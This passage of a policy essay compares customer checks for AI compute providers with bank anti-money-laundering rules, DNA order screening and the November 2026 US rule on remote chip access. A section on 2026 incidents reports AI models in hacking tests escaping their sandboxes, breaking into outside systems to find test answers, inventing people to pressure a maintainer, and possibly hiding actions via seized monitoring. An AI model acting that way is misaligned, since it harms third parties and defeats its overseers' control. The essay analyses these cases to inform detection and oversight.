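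Compute providers are in a better position than banks in one respect, because a large training run costs far more than a terrorist attack. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, the $300,000 in the hijackers' accounts would buy 150,000 chip-hours, or about 2×10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the EU threshold. Levi and Reuter put the direct cost of the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings at not much more than $10,000 in total. A provider could hardly overlook someone training a leading model, but a small group that modified or ran an existing model would be as hard to notice as the hijackers were.

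### Lists and government queries

Before the September 11 attacks, the US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al Qaeda operatives in the United States. Their banks did not know this. Both men had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until September 10. On August 27, al Hazmi bought airline tickets with his debit card. With quick access to these records, the FBI could have located both men and, through shared addresses and purchases, connected them to the other hijackers on their flight. But no agent could realistically have called thousands of banks to ask whether either man was a customer.

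The Treasury puts the government's knowledge to use by publishing a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business, and banks check their customers against it. Listing can stop a known organisation, but often only after it has operated for years. Benevolence International Foundation, a charity in Illinois, received more than $15 million between 1995 and 2000, and the government listed it as a supporter of terrorism in 2002. The 9/11 Commission's staff still considered it an open question whether the charity had ever funded al Qaeda. They also reported a general view that the listing process was too cumbersome to help find active terrorist cells.

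Queries seem to have worked better. After 2001, the FBI drew up a list of senior contacts at banks and card companies whom it could reach with a subpoena at any hour. In those years FinCEN also began sending name queries to thousands of institutions, which had two weeks to answer, or sometimes two days in an emergency. In one terrorism investigation, agents had found two bank accounts by ordinary means, and a query turned up 19 more.

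Most of this evidence comes from officials who ran the programmes, and it dates from the programmes' first three years. It is still plausible, because banks can answer a query using only what they know. Levi and Reuter similarly thought that AML controls were unlikely to cut off terrorists' money but might produce useful intelligence.

The queries had practical problems too. At one regional bank, an employee had to email 28 people to answer a single request. Another institution counted 85 people in New York City alone with the same name as Mohamed Atta, one of the plot's leaders. In 2003 the *New York Post* found out about a query and called the people it concerned.

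A similar system would suit compute providers well. If an intelligence agency learned that a group was trying to build a dangerous model, officials could ask every large provider whether the group, its owners or its known front companies were renting chips. Because there are so few large providers, officials might have answers within hours. Identity checks would then be useful without requiring providers to predict anything, since accurate names and owners would make their records searchable.

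The deadlines would need to be short. A US bank has 30 days to report suspicious conduct after discovering it, and another 30 if it cannot identify a suspect. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example took 29 days on 100,000 chips, so a provider could meet the banks' deadline and still report the run after it had finished. A two-day deadline would leave time to stop it.

Some people wanted to give bank staff secret intelligence so that they would know what to look for. The 9/11 Commission's staff advised against it. Such intelligence seldom identifies particular account holders, and banks might close accounts because of unproven allegations. The case against sharing intelligence is even stronger for compute providers, because a provider may be its customer's competitor.

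A more basic limit of queries is that the government has to know whom to ask about. In 2001 it had two names, but it might have none before the first serious misuse of a new kind of model. It would then have to rely on reports triggered by size.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA from sequences sent by researchers are a closer comparison to compute providers than banks are, because they are trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies began to take precautions after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. Many companies now compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who is buying.

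DNA synthesis companies can read what the customer has ordered, whereas a compute provider normally cannot. They also know many dangerous sequences from nature, so they can list them without waiting for an attack, but nobody has a similar list of dangerous training runs.

Researchers can also test the screening with harmless or controlled orders. In 2025 a team from Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked any questions. The team recounts this in *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy that the US think tank IFP published in June 2026. In an earlier test, 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments that together would have been enough to produce the 1918 influenza virus. No company could see what the others were supplying, just as no compute provider can see how many chips its customer rents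 elsewhere.

Newer tests check whether AI can disguise a dangerous sequence. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describes a trial of four screening programs on fragments of sequences that AI had redesigned. The programs' makers had recently updated all four to resist such redesigns. Two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. These results are encouraging for current disguises, but AI tools for designing proteins keep improving. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* treats whether screening can keep up as an open question.

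Testing provides evidence much faster than waiting for disasters. If a company catches 29 test orders in a row, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of similar orders, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. The result applies only to the kinds of orders the testers thought of.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are built around measures like these. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for honest researchers to buy, and attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through. A government could meet or miss all of these goals without an attack ever taking place.

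American rules have moved in the same direction. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but it relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official web page, records that President Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced in May 2025. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main duties. Suppliers must verify their customers, have every order of 50 or more nucleotides screened, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, will write the standards and send test orders to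 check that suppliers meet them. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy binds only people who take federal money for life sciences research. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, so a buyer who wants to avoid screening can look for such a company. Congress is considering bills that would cover all suppliers, and major American DNA companies support the idea. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political progress partly to this support and to rare bipartisan agreement. Industry is more divided over customer checks for compute.

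A regulator could test compute providers in much the same way. Its staff could set up a company with an obscure foreign owner, try to rent 10,000 chips, and see whether the provider asks about the owner and the purpose. They could withdraw before paying, so a test would cost little. It would show whether the provider carries out its checks, but not whether the checks would reveal a dangerous model, because there is no agreed list of the signs of a dangerous customer.

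### The incidents of 2026

Someone could object that some harm from AI has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SiliconANGLE, the models were looking for the solutions to their test, which Hugging Face stored in a database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

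The incident led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

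That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

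These cases partly answer the complaint that there is nothing to learn from. They show that a model can attack real systems without any person intending it, and they give investigators records to study. Such incidents are also more common than disasters, so a regulator could see sooner whether they were becoming rarer. But they fall far short of the catastrophes that motivate compute oversight, and nobody knows how many incidents to expect for each disaster. Even the rate of incidents depends heavily on the conditions, from 8 percent of runs in AISI's test to six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in Anthropic's review.

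A compute provider would probably have noticed very little of the incidents. Identity checks would have shown highly reputable customers: OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute. Chip-hours and power readings would have shown models running, as expected for these organisations. None of the incidents required a new training run, so a report on training would not have covered them.

Monitoring network traffic is more promising. AISI's security staff discovered their incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. A provider that monitored outgoing connections might have flagged either incident. But it would have learned only that someone was using its machines for hacking, which is the problem behind President Trump's 2021 order. If it had then called the customer,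 it might have dropped the matter on hearing that the customer was running a hacking test. AISI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on July 28, three days after the unauthorised activity began.

The provider hosting the attacked systems may be better placed to detect an attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own servers. The OpenAI models also reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team. A compute provider could look for such break-ins as part of protecting its customers. It cannot count on customers to notice first, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and nobody found it for three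 months.

Anthropic found the incidents by reading what its models had written while they worked. In a later, larger search, it first scanned its records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found the three known incidents and a fourth that had already come to light, but no others as serious. A simple scan followed by a careful review can therefore find extremely rare events if the searcher can read the contents. Developers can search their own models' transcripts this way, but compute providers normally cannot read them.

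A provider's records could still help investigators after such an incident. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including login details for its security monitoring tool. An agent that gained control of a developer's monitoring might hide its actions there, but it would find it harder to alter billing and network records held by another company. Developers that run models in their own data centres have no outside record unless they arrange for one.

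## The legal power behind the duty: bank licences and chip exports

A compute provider's records of a developer's computing are useful to a government only if it can make the provider keep them and hand them over. A government can threaten to revoke a bank's operating licence, but no such licence is needed to rent out chips. The United States does control who may buy the most advanced chips, however, and in November 2026 it began using that control to decide who may rent them abroad.

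### Why banks obey

An American bank needs a charter from a federal or state regulator and, in practice, federal deposit insurance. Since 1992, regulators have been able to start proceedings to withdraw either one after a court convicts a bank of money laundering. No large bank has lost its charter this way, because closing it would hurt millions of innocent customers. But regulators can also restrict what a bank does, including how much it grows. Large banks have often treated fines as a business expense, but they can't pay to escape a limit on growth. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, barred its American retail banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets.

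Federal or state examiners inspect every insured bank, generally once every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners who work there all year. Examiners don't have to suspect a crime before they read a bank's records. They also review its anti-money-laundering procedures and can compare its accounts with the reports it sent to FinCEN. If a customer deposited $50,000 in cash and FinCEN has no report of it, the examiner can ask why. Without this access, examiners couldn't tell whether a bank that filed no reports had any transactions it should have reported.

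Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, but enforcement was weak, and many banks paid little attention to the law for more than 14 years. In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. It was fined $500,000, about 0.04 percent of the unreported money. Dozens of other banks then admitted that they too had failed to file reports, probably because they feared a criminal conviction and publicity rather than a fine of that size.

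Egan and Heim cited this episode as a reason for large fines, but it seems better evidence for making detection credible. The legal duty hadn't changed, but other banks had learned that the government was checking and would prosecute a respected institution. They responded by filing the missing paperwork, which is much easier to achieve than a fall in laundering.

### What a foreign bank can lose

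American regulators can also put pressure on banks they do not license. A bank in Latvia that wants to send dollars to Indonesia usually needs an account at an American bank, or at another bank that has one, because most large dollar payments pass through the United States. Since 2001 the Treasury has been able to order American banks to close a foreign bank's accounts if it finds that the bank is a serious money-laundering concern.

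In February 2018 FinCEN proposed this measure against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks, before FinCEN had made the order final, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The American government could not revoke ABLV's charter and had no examiner in Riga.

FATF puts pressure on governments without a treaty or the power to fine anyone. Its members assess each other's laws and how well they apply them. Banks elsewhere may avoid customers from a country on FATF's lists, which gives that country's government a financial reason to get it removed. A government can satisfy part of the assessment by passing laws, which may help explain why nearly every country has an AML regime even though Nazzari and Reuter could find no decline in laundering.

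### No licence for renting out chips

A company can buy 10,000 chips in Texas and start renting them out without any agency's approval as a compute provider, though it may need permits for the building and its power supply. No agency routinely inspects its customer files or can withdraw its right to operate. The draft identification rule of 2024 would have required an annual certificate from each provider, with a budget for about two full-time officials to review notifications. Under that system, a provider could have neglected its duties for years, as the banks did before 1985, with little risk of discovery.

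The draft left out American customers because it was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats that come mostly from abroad. Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or pass to foreigners. If an American company with American owners rents chips in Texas from an American provider, neither law gives the government an obvious way to demand a report.

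President Biden's 2023 order instead relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry for war, to require reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters. Lawyers disagreed about whether the act could support routine reporting in peacetime, and President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. A lasting duty covering domestic customers would need a firmer legal basis, most likely a new statute like the one Congress passed for banks.

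Such a statute would also have to address the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that sell remote computing to the public from voluntarily giving the government their customers' records. The Act has exceptions, including when the customer consents or an emergency threatens someone's life. The law requires banks to report suspicious customers and protects them from lawsuits for doing so, but a compute provider that sent the same kind of report based only on suspicion might be breaking the law.

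Congress could write an exception, and the Constitution would probably allow a narrow one. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in the bank's records of their accounts. The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. An invoice for 10,000 chips is much more like a bank record than a location history. But a government that wanted providers to search a customer's code and training data should expect a serious challenge in court.

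### Power over the next chip

The United States has far more power over data centres abroad, provided their operators want American technology. It claims authority over the export of advanced AI chips, even those made in Taiwan, if their design or production relies on certain American software or equipment. People who break export rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face large fines. The Commerce Department can also forbid anyone to supply a violator with goods under US control.

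That last power can be as destructive as the loss of dollar payments. In April 2018 Commerce barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had made false statements to the US government after an earlier case about sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted for ten years a compliance team chosen by Commerce, whose members were in effect US government examiners inside the company.

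A bank needs dollars every day, but a data centre can run the chips it already has for years, so it mainly stands to lose the next delivery. The threat of being cut off is therefore stronger against a company that wants to grow or replace old hardware than against one that has bought all it needs.

For a long time the government did not use this power over rentals. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore need a licence to ship a chip to Shanghai but not to let a customer there use the same chip over the internet.

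### Customer checks as a condition of sale

In January 2026 BIS attached customer checks to some chip sales to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also made some sales there easier. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export these chips with a presumption of refusal. It now decides case by case for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and below a limit on memory speed, if the exporter meets a set of conditions. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips.

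The KYC procedures and the list of remote users are among those conditions. The conditions impose a duty without a general licensing law, because the buyer accepts the checks in return for the chips. But a company that doesn't apply for this kind of licence never takes on the duty, and BIS has to find out whether a buyer in China keeps its promises after the chips arrive.

Congress has considered a broader power. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House passed the bill by a large bipartisan majority in January 2026, but it had apparently not become law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

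The annual defence bill gives Congress another chance to change chip controls. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to pass a bill that would not harm the chip industry.

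### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on November 19, three days after its release. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual consultation beforehand. The customer-identification rule, by comparison, went through two rounds of comments and never took effect.

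Under the new control, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The control also covers computing power provided to or for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS counts access above 12,000,000 TPP as significant. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

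Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company has 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a customer wants to rent 1,000 of them, which together have about 15.8 million TPP. The customer's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, and its registration in Singapore makes no difference. A supplier that knows it is shipping the chips for this customer needs a licence. If the chips are already in Malaysia and other customers have been using them, the data-centre company needs a licence before it gives the new customer access. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company had no part in the original export.

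The rule's wording includes indirect access and computing done "for" a company in a listed country, so it also covers a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners that rents chips to run the Shanghai parent's work. The data-centre company would still have to discover the arrangement.

"Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 draft and includes awareness of a high probability. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Of the US rules now in force, this is the closest to a KYC duty for compute. Its wording is broader than bank practice in one respect, because it covers any ownership, while banks generally look for owners with at least 25 percent. But whether a licence is needed depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent,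 so an exporter that finds a 10 percent Chinese shareholder would have reason to ask questions but would not necessarily have to apply for a licence.

The threshold applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A data-centre company therefore can't avoid it by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The company also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so a server assembled abroad counts if it holds a controlled chip.

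Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The wording fits the government's power, since it cannot easily take the old chips away but can block the sale of new ones. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. That objection has some force, because BIS had said for years that its rules did not cover cloud access.

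The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS does not regard as the same threat to national security. This spares a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips, but a data-centre company has to know what its customer is running before it can rely on the exemption. A customer could describe a training cluster as a recommender system, and the provider would need usage data to check the claim.

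The rule separately requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Malaysian company's supplier would therefore need a licence to send it new chips even if the company had no Chinese customers, but a supplier that filed the reports would not need this licence to send chips to an American company in Malaysia.

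The rule also formally repeals President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created worldwide tiers of chip licences but was never enforced. The repeal removes the Diffusion Rule's export classification for AI model weights as well. The government therefore limits the computing power a Chinese company can rent, but has dropped a planned control on the model weights produced with that power, which are much easier to copy and send abroad.

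Chips that stay in the United States do not appear to trigger the new control. If the same Shanghai company rented 1,000 chips in Virginia, BIS would have no export, re-export or transfer abroad to license. Older rules forbid Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training is apparently still allowed. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud access but not entirely reversed it. The Remote Access Security Act would still matter, partly because it could close this gap.

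### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold therefore corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824}\approx 758\ \text{chips},$$

or roughly 760 H100s. At two dollars per chip-hour, they would cost about $13 million a year. The customer used as an example throughout, with 10,000 chips, would be 13 times over the limit.

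At 40 percent of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, 758 chips would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{758\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx3.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 382 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten and a half years. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one site could not train a model of that size before it was badly out of date.

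A customer limited to 758 chips couldn't carry out the largest training runs, but it could still train useful models or adapt existing ones. V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was among the best models with public weights when it appeared at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 758 chips, that would take roughly five months, not counting the experiments before the successful run.

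The customer could also split its rental, taking 750 chips at each of eight data centres run by unrelated companies, for a total of 6,000. Even if working across eight sites required 1.5 times as much compute, as in the experiments that Epoch AI cites, the customer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in about 72 days. BIS might argue that the training run itself linked the sites. But each provider would see only its own 750 chips and might have no reason to suspect that the customer was using other sites, in which case it would lack the knowledge the rule requires.

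The text also leaves some doubt about whether the limit at a single site applies to each customer or to all of them together. It mentions significant computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each, or 7,000 in total, but if it applies to all of them together, they could have only 758 between them. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on both the threshold and how to add up computing power.

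### Permission instead of suspicion

Both sets of rules require a company to find out who owns its customers, but the new licence works differently from a bank's duty to report suspicions.

| | Bank's suspicious activity report | Licence under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Conduct that looks suspicious | The location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent, and access above 12,000,000 TPP |
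| When | Usually within 30 days of discovery | Before the export, transfer or change of use |
| How sure the company must be | It suspects or has reason to suspect | It knows, or is aware of a high probability |
| Who decides about the service | Usually the bank | BIS |
| Are American customers covered? | Yes | No, unless their ultimate parent is in a listed country |

The closest equivalent in banking is the sanctions list, which also forbids a service because of who the customer is. But the Treasury's list mostly names particular people and organisations, while the November rule covers every company from China whose order exceeds a certain size. Under that rule, a Shanghai drug company designing a vaccine needs a licence, but a Canadian or American company training a reckless model does not.

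Requiring permission suits the purpose BIS gives. The government wants to keep companies in certain countries from gaining computing power that could serve their armies and intelligence services, and it doesn't have to prove that a particular company plans to use it that way. The decision comes before the customer has the chips, which solves the timing problem that makes bank-style reports a poor fit for training runs, and the provider doesn't have to guess which customers are dangerous.

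But the rule contributes very little to Egan and Heim's other aim, early warning about the most capable models from any country, because the largest developers are mostly American and the government learns nothing about them from the rule.

Because BIS decides licences case by case, it could approve a customer on condition that the data centre keeps usage records, reports changes and admits inspectors. The US might then supervise a data centre in Malaysia with one large Chinese customer more closely than any data centre in Texas.

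### Who will check

BIS has a few hundred employees to enforce controls on goods ranging from machine tools to chips. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries on the new list. These officers visit companies to check whether controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. That works for machine tools, but an officer who finds 5,000 chips in the right building cannot tell from the visit who is using them from another country. To find out, the officer would have to examine contracts, payments and usage records.

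BIS has to enforce a rule that, according to its own announcement, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, as far as the fellow knew, this had never happened before with a BIS rule. The Treasury's involvement could be useful because it has decades of experience with sanctions and company ownership, but BIS will still have to process the applications.

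Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. If officials are still trying to establish where one of the region's largest buyers sent physical chips, they will find remote use harder to track.

The US government therefore wants other countries to help, and it threatens to penalise those that tolerate evasion. The rule mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and bans on particular companies. FATF also punishes countries for weak enforcement by listing them, but it publishes its standards, its members assess each other, and the United States must be assessed too. With chip exports, the US government alone sets the standard, judges compliance and imposes the penalty. It can act faster than FATF, but Malaysia or Brazil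 can reasonably suspect that trade policy will influence its judgements.

### Non-American chips and clouds

Morrison Foerster attribute the government's retreat from the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 partly to protests from industry and American allies. Businesses are likely to object that the new rule restricts ordinary companies from China, such as carmakers and game developers, which may need more than 760 chips and pose no military threat. The exemption for recommender systems will not help these companies. Businesses are also likely to object to the cost, because a data centre with customers from many countries may have to separate its chips into different facilities, or turn some customers away to be safe.

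The most important objection is that strict rules will drive customers to chips and clouds outside American control. This has happened to some extent with money, as countries under sanctions have looked for ways to trade without dollars. If it happened with chips, the United States would lose sales and its means of imposing customer checks abroad.

For clouds, the argument is weak. The export control applies to the chip wherever it is, so a customer who leaves an American provider for one in Singapore gains nothing if both use Nvidia hardware. The customer has to find a provider whose chips the United States does not control, and the obvious supplier of those is Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend chips. But in May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology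 to make them.

The argument is stronger for chips, but it depends on Chinese chips remaining scarce. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, including the foreign chips they bought. They have little reason to send Chinese chips abroad while they cannot get enough at home. For now, a data centre in Malaysia that gave up Nvidia chips would have trouble replacing them.

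That could change faster than it would with the dollar. People use dollars mainly because everyone else does, so a rival currency would not be as useful until a large part of the world adopted it. A rival chip is useful to its first buyer if it is fast enough and the software works. The United States can make its conditions quite strict while its chips are far ahead, but every condition gives foreign buyers another reason to buy an alternative.
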